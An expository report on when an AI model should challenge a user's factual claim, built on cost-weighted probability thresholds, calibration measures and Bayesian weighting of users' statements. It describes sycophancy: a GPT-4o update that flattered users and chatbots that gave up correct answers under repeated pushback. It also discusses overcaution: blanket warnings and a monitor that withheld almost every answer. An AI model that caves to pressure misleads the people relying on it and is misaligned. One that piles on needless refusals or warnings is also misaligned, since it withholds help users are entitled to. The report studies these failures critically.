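# Calibrated confidence as the trigger for challenging a user's claim

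## What the rule says and what it is for

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write replies to users' messages. Users sometimes make false statements of fact, and an assistant with reason to doubt a statement can say so or let it stand. One proposed rule is that the assistant should object only when its estimated probability that the user is wrong passes a threshold. The threshold should depend on how much harm would come from challenging a true statement and from letting a false one stand.

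Suppose a user asks for a ten-day plan for Bali and mentions that her passport runs out four months after the flight home, "so that's fine". The assistant's training has left it with a rough association between foreign travel and a six-month validity requirement, but nothing firm about Indonesia. Indonesia does in fact require six months on arrival. If the assistant writes the itinerary and passes over the remark, the airline may turn her away at check-in. That is a missed objection: silence or agreement when the user's claim was wrong. Now change the destination to London. Britain asks only that a visitor's passport stay valid for the whole visit, so the same remark is correct. An assistant that tells her to renew has made a false objection, and she may pay for an urgent replacement that she does not need. (An objection, here and throughout, is any reply in which the assistant tells the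 user that a claim is or may be wrong. "You might want to check that" counts.)

An assistant can easily avoid one of these errors, either by objecting to everything, so that it never misses a wrong claim, or by never objecting, so that it never troubles a user who is right. Making an assistant blunter or more agreeable across the board therefore mostly trades one error for the other. The rule is meant to make that trade deliberately for each claim, taking into account the harm each error would do.

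To apply the rule, an assistant needs to estimate the probability that the claim is wrong, the harm of failing to object if it is, and the harm of objecting if it isn't. For the Bali trip, a missed objection could mean a lost holiday, while a false one would mean a few minutes on a government website, so even a modest suspicion justifies speaking. If the user had instead got the founding date of a temple slightly wrong in a chatty aside, the error would matter much less, and the assistant would want to be surer before objecting. These consequences are often hard to judge from within a conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

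A policy has to connect the probability to the two losses. The simplest policy is a single number, the objection threshold or p*, above which objecting has the lower expected loss. A short formula gives p* from the two losses. The policy can fail even when the estimate is sound, because the model may not act on it. Finally, the wording has to convey how confident the model is. Stating a 15% suspicion as a flat correction misleads the user, and so does mentioning a near-certainty as a timid aside.

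The rule covers claims that can be true or false, such as the claim that the passport meets Indonesia's requirement. Once she knows it doesn't, she can decide for herself whether to risk the trip anyway. The rule doesn't cover that decision, even if she is very likely to regret it, because regretting a choice is different from having a fact wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

The rule compares a probability with a fixed number, so the size of the probability matters. Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among claims that a well-calibrated assistant gives a 20% chance of being wrong, about a fifth are wrong, and the same match holds at 50%, 80% and every other level.

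The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group between average confidence and the actual share, and average the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

$n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. A perfect score is zero. Most research uses the measure to compare a model's confidence in its own answers with the share of those answers that are correct. For the objection rule, it compares the model's probability that the user is wrong with the share of users' claims that are wrong.

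Discrimination is how well confidence ranks cases, regardless of the numbers' actual values. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim received a higher probability of being wrong than a randomly chosen right claim, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

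A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose users make 100 claims, 30 of which are wrong, and Assistant A gives every claim a 30% chance of being wrong. Its calibration is perfect because 30% of the claims are wrong, so its ECE is zero. But every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Under the rule, A objects to all 100 claims or to none, wherever the threshold is set.

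Assistant B gives each of the 30 wrong claims a 95% chance of being wrong and each of the 70 right ones a 60% chance. Its AUROC is 1, but it is very poorly calibrated. The gap is 5 points in the first group and 60 in the second, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.435. With a threshold of 50%, B objects to every claim and makes 70 false objections.

B is easier to repair. Anyone with a batch of checked claims can learn what B's two numbers correspond to and convert them, and B will then object to exactly the right 30 claims. No conversion helps A, because its numbers contain no information about which claims are bad. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will object to the right claims.

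ECE can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an assistant assigns a 50% chance of being true to each of ten medical claims, eight of which are wrong, and to each of ten geographical claims, two of which are wrong. Half of the twenty claims are wrong, so the group looks perfectly calibrated. But the assistant greatly overestimates how likely the medical claims are to be true, and a missed objection is likely to do the most harm in medicine.

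### Preference training and sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape how it replies, largely through preference training. People choose the better of several replies, or a second model that imitates their judgments (a reward model) scores the replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer builds the reward model first and then trains the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs of replies. The judgments record which replies people liked, which are not always the true ones. Preference training can also damage a model's calibration.

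Sycophancy is agreeing with a user, or yielding to one, for reasons other than evidence. The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the company's description of the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and its explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In Willison's favourite example, the chatbot called a Reddit user's openly absurd business idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its core training techniques and to have users do more testing before release.

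What happens to a correct answer under pressure matters more for the rule than flattery, which is easier to see. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a small test in which the podcast host Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia, got the right answer, Canberra, and then pushed back three times. Sargent first asked "Are you sure?", then claimed to be "pretty sure it's Sydney", and finally complained of frustration and demanded that the chatbot give in. Only the second push contains any evidence, and very little, since many people make that mistake. A well-calibrated chatbot's confidence in Canberra would drop slightly after the second push and stay there after the third. The same page reports research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated pushing led chatbots to endorse plain falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, although the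 university adds that AI companies have made substantial changes since.

User frustration also complicates the rule, because it looks like a harm caused by objecting. If a developer gives it full weight, the threshold for objecting will rise whenever users dislike correction, and the rule itself will produce sycophancy. The developer has to base the threshold on the harm of being misinformed and the harm of acting on a needless correction, and give displeasure little weight.

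### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. One of the new version's five organising values is honesty and transparency, which covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

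OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. A user can override a "user-level" default only by asking explicitly, while hints in the context can be enough to override a "guideline". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of the February 2025 version, lists the ban on sycophancy at user level and places expressing uncertainty and highlighting possible misalignments one step lower, among the guidelines. Under that arrangement, a user's brisk manner could justify fewer caveats, but flattery would require an explicit request. In March 2026, OpenAI defended the firmer status of truthfulness, arguing that a model's factual stance should not change with the mood of a conversation.

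OpenAI's guidance on apparent mistakes has expanded over time. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the model not to apply an instruction "suspected to be mistaken", but did not specify how strong the suspicion must be. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The passport remark is such a premise. On disagreement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October revision about a user who may come to regret an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should warn people and then let them go ahead.

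OpenAI describes the Spec's method for grey areas as rubrics, which list considerations to balance by judgment, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". Stakes are among these considerations. The October 2025 version gives wrong medication doses as an example of harm from a model's errors, and names expressing uncertainty as one way to limit it. When the user is the one mistaken about a dose, there is the further question of when to interrupt. The rubric on side effects favours reversible actions and effort in proportion to the goal, but it applies more to a model's actions in the world than to what it says about a user's beliefs. For objections, the hard cases are those near the threshold, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases.

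In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic generally prefers cultivated judgment to clear rules, because rules don't cover every situation. It favors rules when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

Askell and colleagues take their examples mostly from programming. A model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a repair done, it can voice its concerns and should then do it the user's way. Both examples involve a fault or disagreement that is already clear to the model, so they leave open what it should do about a line of code that is 20% likely to be a bug. Askell and colleagues do recognise risks on both sides. They reject "hedge-everything,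 refuse-if-in-doubt" help and hold that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, but they also worry that a model which valued helpfulness for its own sake could become obsequious.

One of their arguments is a reason not to train a numerical rule into a model directly. They report that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it sees itself. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, which might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Training a model to object at 20% could plausibly have the same effect.

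The two documents' own list of exceptions, however, gives the threshold some support. Yielding under repeated pressure is a case where judgment has proved fragile and users have something to gain by pushing. A threshold also lets an outsider check whether the assistant spoke up about the claims it rated as probably wrong. Developers can run this check without putting the number into the assistant's instructions, so the rule and the two documents are less opposed than they look.

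### Other policies

The simplest alternative is to voice every doubt, which amounts to setting the rule's threshold close to zero for every claim, regardless of stakes. The assistant then hides nothing and doesn't have to estimate consequences, and the user, who knows her situation better, decides which doubts matter. But a language model can find some small doubt about almost any sentence, and a user who has read nine pointless caveats may skim the tenth, even if it is an important one about her passport.

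Another policy is to object only when asked. The assistant then respects the request as the user made it, which suits someone drafting fiction or an expert who does not want a lecture. It also doesn't have to guess at consequences it cannot see. But this policy protects people only from errors they already suspect. The traveller to Bali has no reason to ask about her passport, because she thinks it is fine.

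The assistant can also follow the instruction and note its doubt afterwards, by giving the user the itinerary and suggesting at the end that she check Indonesia's entry rules. Both companies' documents lean toward this approach where the user and the model disagree about what to do. A false objection then does much less harm, since a user who was right loses only the time it takes to read a sentence. The approach works less well when doing the task causes the damage. A note that arrives after the assistant has booked a non-refundable flight, or built a long analysis on a false figure, comes too late to help much. Someone also still has to decide which doubts are worth mentioning, since otherwise the assistant would again voice all of them.

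## How the cost of an error sets the threshold

The formula for the objection threshold comes from comparing the expected cost of objecting with that of staying silent. Let p be the assistant's probability that the user's claim is wrong. An objection does harm only if the claim was right, which has probability 1 − p. Silence does harm only if the claim was wrong, which has probability p. With C_false for the cost of a false objection and C_missed for the cost of a missed one, the expected costs are:

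$$\text{objecting: } (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \qquad\qquad \text{staying silent: } p\,C_{\text{missed}}$$

As p rises, objecting gets cheaper and silence gets dearer, so the two costs are equal at exactly one point. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a false objection always costs 1, the threshold depends on the cost of a missed one:

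| The user's claim | C_missed | p* |
|---|---|---|
| The founding date of a temple, in a chatty aside | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A figure where an error and a needless correction do equal harm | 1 | 0.50 |
| The dose of a drug that the user is about to take | 19 | 0.05 |

Suppose 100 users each state a dose, and each dose has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that a false objection does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 19. Objecting to every dose would produce about 90 false objections, for 90 units of harm. Staying silent would miss about ten errors, for 190 units. The assistant should therefore object to every dose, even though each objection is probably needless.

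The threshold depends only on how bad a missed error is relative to a needless objection, so a developer doesn't have to assign an absolute value to the harm of a drug error. They can instead decide how many needless objections they would accept to prevent one missed error. If the answer is n, the threshold is 1/(n + 1). Conversely, a developer who picks a threshold of 20% is treating a missed error as four times as bad as a needless objection.

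The formula assumes that a correct objection prevents all of the harm, but often it won't, because some users will ignore it. If half of them take the wrong dose anyway, an objection prevents 9.5 units of harm on average instead of 19, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. C_missed is therefore best read as the harm that an objection would prevent.

### Where the rule comes from

An earlier form of the rule was developed for machines that read print. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treats the reading of worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Weights measure the consequences of each decision, and the best system has the lowest expected loss. The system may also decline to name a character, which is called rejection. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the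 best rejection rule and how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

Suppose a system chooses between two classes, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and a loss of c for declining to answer. Under Chow's rule, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents it, the system answers only if one class has a probability above 1 − c. If c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A system with one fixed threshold only has to place each case on the correct side of it, but an assistant that meets thresholds of 5%, 50% and 80% in the same conversation needs accurate probabilities across the whole range.

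Chow's rule gives a rejection the same penalty whether or not the machine would have been right, whereas the objection formula penalizes an objection only when the user was right. A closer match is the treatment threshold in medicine, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Substituting C_missed for B and C_false for H gives p*.

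In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer then added the option of running a test first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For an assistant that can search the web, looking the claim up is the test. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the expected cost of testing as the cost of the test plus the cost of the errors that still occur.

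Apply this to the drug dose, where a missed error costs 19 and a false objection costs 1. Suppose a search costs the user 0.2 in waiting time, catches 90% of wrong doses and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. Searching first then costs

$$0.2 + 0.1 \times 19\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

Searching first has a lower expected loss than staying silent once p, the estimated probability that the claim is wrong, exceeds about 1.5%. It also has a lower expected loss than objecting outright until p reaches about 26%. At p = 5%, the expected loss is 0.34 for searching first and 0.95 for either silence or an immediate objection.

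Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalised the threshold to any automatic classifier and stressed that the best action may be the one that suits the less likely case. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud passes 23%, and a $2,000 payment once it passes 3%. Because the costs vary by payment, no single threshold suits every payment, and the same is true of users' claims.

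Elkan also warns that every cost must be measured from the same baseline. Someone scoring an assistant might subtract 19 points for each dangerous dose it misses and add 19 for each one it catches. This counts the same harm twice and lowers the threshold from 5% to about 2.6%.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied expected utility to a software assistant that interrupts people. LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the assistant does and what the user wants, then found the probability p* at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. Asking usually bothers the user less than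 an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one, so there are two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one.

The utilities in Horvitz's account change from moment to moment. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the help doesn't come.

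The middle option works less well for objections. LookOut was uncertain about what the user wanted, and the user could settle that by answering. A user who has the dose wrong usually can't settle it, and asking "are you sure?" will mostly bring back the same mistaken belief. (A hedged objection is another middle option, with costs of its own.)

### Thresholds set by a cap on false alarms

Setting the threshold this way requires someone to state the costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this is hard when an error and a rejection have different physical units. A drug error and a wasted minute are no easier to compare. The alternative is to limit one quantity and optimise the other. Chow had already proposed a way to do this in 1957, which was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate.

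Franc and colleagues prove that the best system rejects cases whose expected loss is above a threshold, whether the designer sets a penalty for each rejection, caps the average loss on the answers the system gives, or requires it to answer a minimum share of cases. With a cap or a minimum, the system may also have to choose at random among cases exactly on the threshold to meet that limit exactly.

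A cap on false objections also amounts to a threshold on p, because an assistant that may challenge only a small share of correct claims will catch the most errors by challenging the claims most likely to be wrong. But this threshold depends on the mix of claims that users make, not on the harm.

Suppose a well-calibrated assistant checks 1,000 drug doses. It gives 50 of them an 80% chance of being wrong, 150 a 20% chance and 800 a 2% chance. About 914 doses are right, so if the assistant may object to at most 2% of right doses, it can make 18 false objections. It can expect to make ten by objecting to the 50 most doubtful doses, and the other eight by objecting to ten of the next 150, chosen at random. It must then stay silent about the remaining 140, of which about 28 are wrong. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a false objection, missing those 28 does as much harm as 532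 false objections. Objecting to all 140 would have produced about 112.

A cap still has practical advantages. Anyone with a set of checked claims can verify it by counting. The cost formula needs calibrated probabilities, but a cap needs only a good ranking of the claims, because the developer can adjust the threshold until the count meets the cap. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces the unknown costs with two separate limits on reject rates. A developer could similarly allow more false objections about medicine than about temples, so that the caps partly reflect how harmful an error in each subject is.

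Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, use both methods in one system. Their agents answer questions about hospital patients by writing database queries, and a monitor called Sentinel reads each agent's transcript while the agent works. Sentinel judges the agent's answers, not a user's claims, but it makes the same kind of decision.

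An exit gate stops the agent when a question appears to have no answer in the database. Song and colleagues chose the highest threshold for the gate that wrongly stopped at most 0.5% of the answerable questions in a calibration set.

Sentinel uses Chow's rule for finished answers. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, so Sentinel delivers an answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). This minimum is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 when λ is 1, 4 or 9. In this report's terms, the cost of a false alarm is 1, the cost of a missed error is λ, and the corresponding values of p* are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

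At the lowest stakes, Sentinel raised the average score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 0.08 to 0.24. The agent answered 55% of questions instead of 84%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 54% to 69%. Chow's rule accounted for nearly all of the gain, because only 3% of the questions were unanswerable and the gate had few to screen out.

The cost rule would have worked poorly with uncorrected scores. Before recalibration, the monitor gave 44% of GPT-4o-mini's delivered answers in the calibration set a score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those answers were right. At λ = 9, they would have lost an average of 1.9 points each. Song and colleagues therefore recalibrated the scores before applying the threshold.

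### Whose costs count

The formula takes the two costs as given, but one mistake can harm the user, the developer and other people by very different amounts. For example, a nurse might misstate a dose when she asks an assistant to lay out a medication schedule. If the assistant objects to a correct dose, she loses a minute checking the patient's chart, which we can count as a loss of 1. If a missed error brings her reprimands and worry that count as a loss of 3, her own losses put the threshold at 25%. If the patient's loss is 16, the total loss from a missed error is 19 and the threshold falls to 5%.

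Besides displeasing users, a developer may fear a lawsuit over a missed error, which gives it a reason to lower the threshold and add defensive warnings about everything. A developer that counts its own losses is tuning the assistant to protect itself, and the nurse and her patient have no reason to accept the result.

The case for letting users decide how much some errors matter is stronger. Horvitz let LookOut's users specify the utilities or choose the thresholds directly. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original treatment threshold left out the decision-maker's values, and they add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In their version, doubling that weight doubles the threshold.

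However, a patient weighs harms to herself, while the nurse would be discounting harms to someone else. Users could reasonably set the weight on their own losses, with the developer setting a minimum for losses to others. A novelist could then switch off corrections to dates, but the nurse would still receive corrections to doses. The developer would have to guess who else is affected, and would sometimes guess wrong.

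The stated harm of an error can also differ from the harm people act on. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, six case descriptions that stated the benefits and harms of treatment. As the formula predicts, fewer chose to treat when the threshold was higher. But a model that mixed calculation with regret and intuition matched their choices better than expected utility alone, even though the instructions gave them the threshold for the basic version of each case. The survey was small and used hypothetical patients, but it suggests that people who decide by feel how much each of an assistant's mistakes matters will give extra weight to whichever they would most regret.

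### When the assistant does not know the stakes

Often the assistant doesn't know the cost of an error. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) hold that no action is justified when a cost is missing, and they train models to name the missing cost and decline to choose. An assistant in conversation can't decline to choose between challenging a claim and letting it pass, because saying nothing lets it pass.

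The assistant can instead use the average cost of a missed error. Suppose a user mentions a dose, and the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that she is writing a novel, where a missed error costs 0.25, and a 10% chance that she is about to take the drug, where it costs 19. If the dose is equally likely to be wrong in either case, the expected cost of a missed error is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.125, and the threshold is 32%. Averaging the two thresholds, 80% and 5%, would give 72.5%, which is far too high because it understates how much worse an error is in the rare case. Assuming that she is writing a novel would put the threshold even further off, at 80%.

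The accuracy of the average depends on the estimates used to calculate it. Zadrozny and Elkan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Elkan (2001), *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, treat costs much like probabilities. Both vary from case to case and are unknown in advance, and a system has to learn to estimate them.

Asking the user whether she is writing a novel is more useful than asking her whether the claim is true, because she knows the answer. The assistant should ask only if her answer could change what it does. If the dose has a 90% chance of being wrong, the assistant should object even if she is writing a novel, and if the chance is 2%, it should stay silent even if she isn't. Between 5% and 80%, the right choice depends on her answer.

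### Low thresholds and constant warnings

With a threshold of 5%, the formula allows as many as 19 out of 20 objections to be false. An assistant with a vague suspicion about every dose would object to every dose, as it would under a policy of voicing every doubt.

Song and colleagues saw a similar result. At λ = 9, the calibrated estimate for GPT-4o passed 0.9 on only three of about 2,100 test questions, so Sentinel withheld almost every answer. The average score was 0.03, far better than the unmonitored agent's −3.02 but exactly what a system would get by refusing every question. Similarly, an assistant that objects to every dose is no more useful than a printed notice telling people to check their doses.

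The fault is mostly in the estimates. A low threshold produces few objections if the assistant can distinguish likely errors from claims that are probably right. Suppose it gives 97% of doses a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 3% a 60% chance. With a threshold of 5%, it objects to three doses in every hundred, and most of those objections are correct. GPT-4o got almost half of its delivered answers wrong, and a more accurate agent would pass the 0.9 mark more often. If the assistant only weakly suspects an error, it can look the claim up first, which in the worked example above had the lowest expected loss over most of the range just above 5%.

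The formula also leaves out the attention that every objection uses up, including the correct ones. If each objection costs an extra amount k whether or not the user was right, the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}} + k}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

For the drug dose, setting k to 1 doubles the threshold to 10%. But k grows as warnings accumulate, and an assistant that sets the threshold separately for each claim can't account for this. A limit on objections per conversation can, provided that the assistant still uses the costs to decide which claims to challenge first, so that it challenges a doubtful dose before a doubtful date.

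## Estimating the probability that the user is wrong

The objection rule uses p, the probability that the user's claim is wrong. A model's confidence in its own answer is the easiest figure to get, but it can differ greatly from p. It reflects what the model would answer if nobody had expressed a view, so it leaves out the user's claim, even though she may know the subject well.

### The user's claim as evidence

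Suppose a pharmacist tells an assistant that a certain tablet is safe to crush. Without her opinion, the assistant estimates an 80% chance that crushing is unsafe. Suppose also that this estimate is accurate and that pharmacists get 90% of such questions right. Across 1,000 questions with the same estimate, crushing is unsafe in 800, and 80 pharmacists wrongly call it safe. It is safe in the other 200, and 180 pharmacists correctly say so. Of the 260 who say "safe", 80 are wrong, or about 31%.

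This is Bayes' rule. If m is the model's own probability that the user's answer is wrong, and r is the share of such questions that users like her get right, then on a question with two possible answers:

$$p = \frac{m(1-r)}{m(1-r) + (1-m)\,r} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

With an objection threshold of 50%, an assistant that used the model's 80% would object, and one that used the 31% would stay silent. With a threshold of 5%, which is appropriate when a mistake would be dangerous, an assistant should object at either estimate, even to a pharmacist. The value of p depends heavily on r. If the user is right half the time, her opinion adds no information and p stays at 80%. If she is right 99% of the time, p falls to about 4%.

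When a question has many possible answers, the model's confidence in its own answer is even less useful for estimating whether the user is wrong. Suppose the model's best guess for a temple's founding date is 1520, with 30% confidence, and the rest of its probability is spread over nearby years. If the user says 1890, the model assigns almost no probability to that date, even though its confidence in 1520 is low. The developer therefore needs the probability that the model assigns to the user's claim.

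### Where the calculation breaks

The 31% figure holds only if the pharmacist's mistakes and the model's are independent, in which case both are wrong on 2% of questions. If both learned from the same outdated handbook, they might both be wrong on 5%. The pharmacist alone would then be wrong on 5% of questions and the model alone on 15%, so when they disagree, there would be a 25% chance that the pharmacist is wrong.

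Counting her opinion twice does more damage. If the model has already read her message, its estimate may already include her opinion. A developer who gets 31% this way and applies the formula again will get less than 5%, and the assistant won't warn the user about a dangerous mistake. Treating three repeats of one opinion as independent would likewise lower p from 80% to about 0.5%.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot and gets back examples chosen to fit it. She treats the examples as independent evidence and becomes overconfident. If she then repeats the hypothesis more firmly, the assistant should not treat her firmness as new information.

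Claimed expertise may also be false, since anyone can type "as a pharmacist". If the user is right only 60% of the time, the probability that she is wrong is 73%, but an assistant that believed her claim of expertise would estimate it at 31%. The assistant should use the average accuracy of people who make such a claim. If half of them are right 90% of the time and half 60% of the time, the average is 75% and p is 57%.

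Some wrong answers are also much more common than others. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the model is 80% sure of its own and splits the rest equally among the other three. A user who is right 90% of the time gives one of those three. If users' mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the probability p that this user is wrong is about 34%. If everyone who gets the question wrong gives the same wrong answer, as many people do in naming Sydney as Australia's capital, p is about 61%, because hearing that answer is much weaker evidence for it.

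A developer with enough checked conversations can avoid most of these assumptions by taking the users' claims that the model alone rated 80% likely to be wrong and counting how many were wrong. The resulting share already reflects common sources, false credentials and popular mistakes. But the developer needs separate counts for different subjects and kinds of user, and has to repeat them when the model changes.

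### How much weight models give to a claim

How much a claim sways a model depends partly on who makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly and added a statement backing a wrong option. The models followed the statement more often when its source was said to have been more accurate in the past. Outside sources that seemed credible swayed them far more than the user's own belief did, but the user's unsupported belief still swayed them more than a neutral third party's.

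Those differences are mostly in the direction Bayes' rule implies, but their size may be wrong. Shapira and colleagues point out that applying the rule requires knowing the model's initial confidence and how informative the source is, and that both are usually unknown in conversation.

A model can also resist users by resisting everyone. In a further test, half the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Shapira and colleagues then set to zero 1,000 internal weights that supported yielding to users in two small open models, and the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. This is a reason to calculate the weight given to the user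 separately, since training a model to discount users may make it discount evidence as well.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, isolated the effect of a credential. They showed a model a question, the evidence for answering it and a dissenting opinion from another AI assistant, described either as a specialist or just as another assistant. The arguments were identical, but the specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash switch sides 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. Across four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points. In a related test, adding "but they may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's switch rate from 7.8% to 1.4%.

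In Tang and Lin's main experiment, the dissenter gave no argument and always took the opposite side from the model, so its opinion carried no information. Disagreement from the supposed expert still lowered the accuracy of all five models tested, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Tang and Lin also work out when changing answers improves accuracy on two-answer questions. A model that is right with probability a gains only if it changes its wrong answers at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it changes its right ones, which is four times the rate for a model with 80% accuracy. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, contradicts its wrong answers at nine times the rate of its right ones, so deferring to her would improve that model's accuracy, though deferring to someone who only claims to be as accurate might not.

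Researchers disagree about how much a user's credentials matter. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which relates yielding to the model's uncertainty, reports that models generally yield more as the user's claimed expertise rises. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier study in which expertise changed sycophancy rates by at most 4.4%. *A Mechanistic View* suggests that models may discount "I am a professor" because any user can say so, and it uses third-person descriptions such as "a Board-Certified Physician" instead.

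*BASIL* (2025) compares models' belief updates with the updates Bayes' rule prescribes. Sycophancy adds to the error when a model already gives new evidence too much weight, but it can accidentally move the model closer to the correct probability when the model gives new evidence too little weight. An accurate final probability therefore doesn't show that the model weighed the user's claim properly.

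### Ways to measure a model's confidence

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A common measure of confidence in an answer of L tokens is the average of their log-probabilities, converted back to a probability:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{everything before it})\right)$$

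The probability a model assigns to its answer reflects its confidence in both the fact and the wording. A model that is equally likely to write "Canberra" or "the capital is Canberra" splits its probability between them. It also tends to assign higher probability to words it has already written, so the probability of an answer can rise without any new evidence.

A variant called P(True) avoids some of this. The developer shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token for "true". This suits the objection rule, because the developer can submit the user's claim directly.

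To get **verbalised confidence**, the developer asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". This works with any model, but the reply may reflect a learned way of talking more than any internal uncertainty (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). The numbers may also be incoherent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models to rate each of the four options on multiple-choice questions separately. Only one option can be right, so the ratings should add up to 100%, but the average totals ran from about 135% to 315% across the three ways of asking, including P(True).

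**Sampling entropy** measures how much a model's answers vary when the developer asks it the same question many times. The developer groups answers with the same meaning and computes $-\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of samples giving answer $k$. Sixteen "unsafe" answers and four "safe" answers give 0.72 bits, while twenty identical answers give zero.

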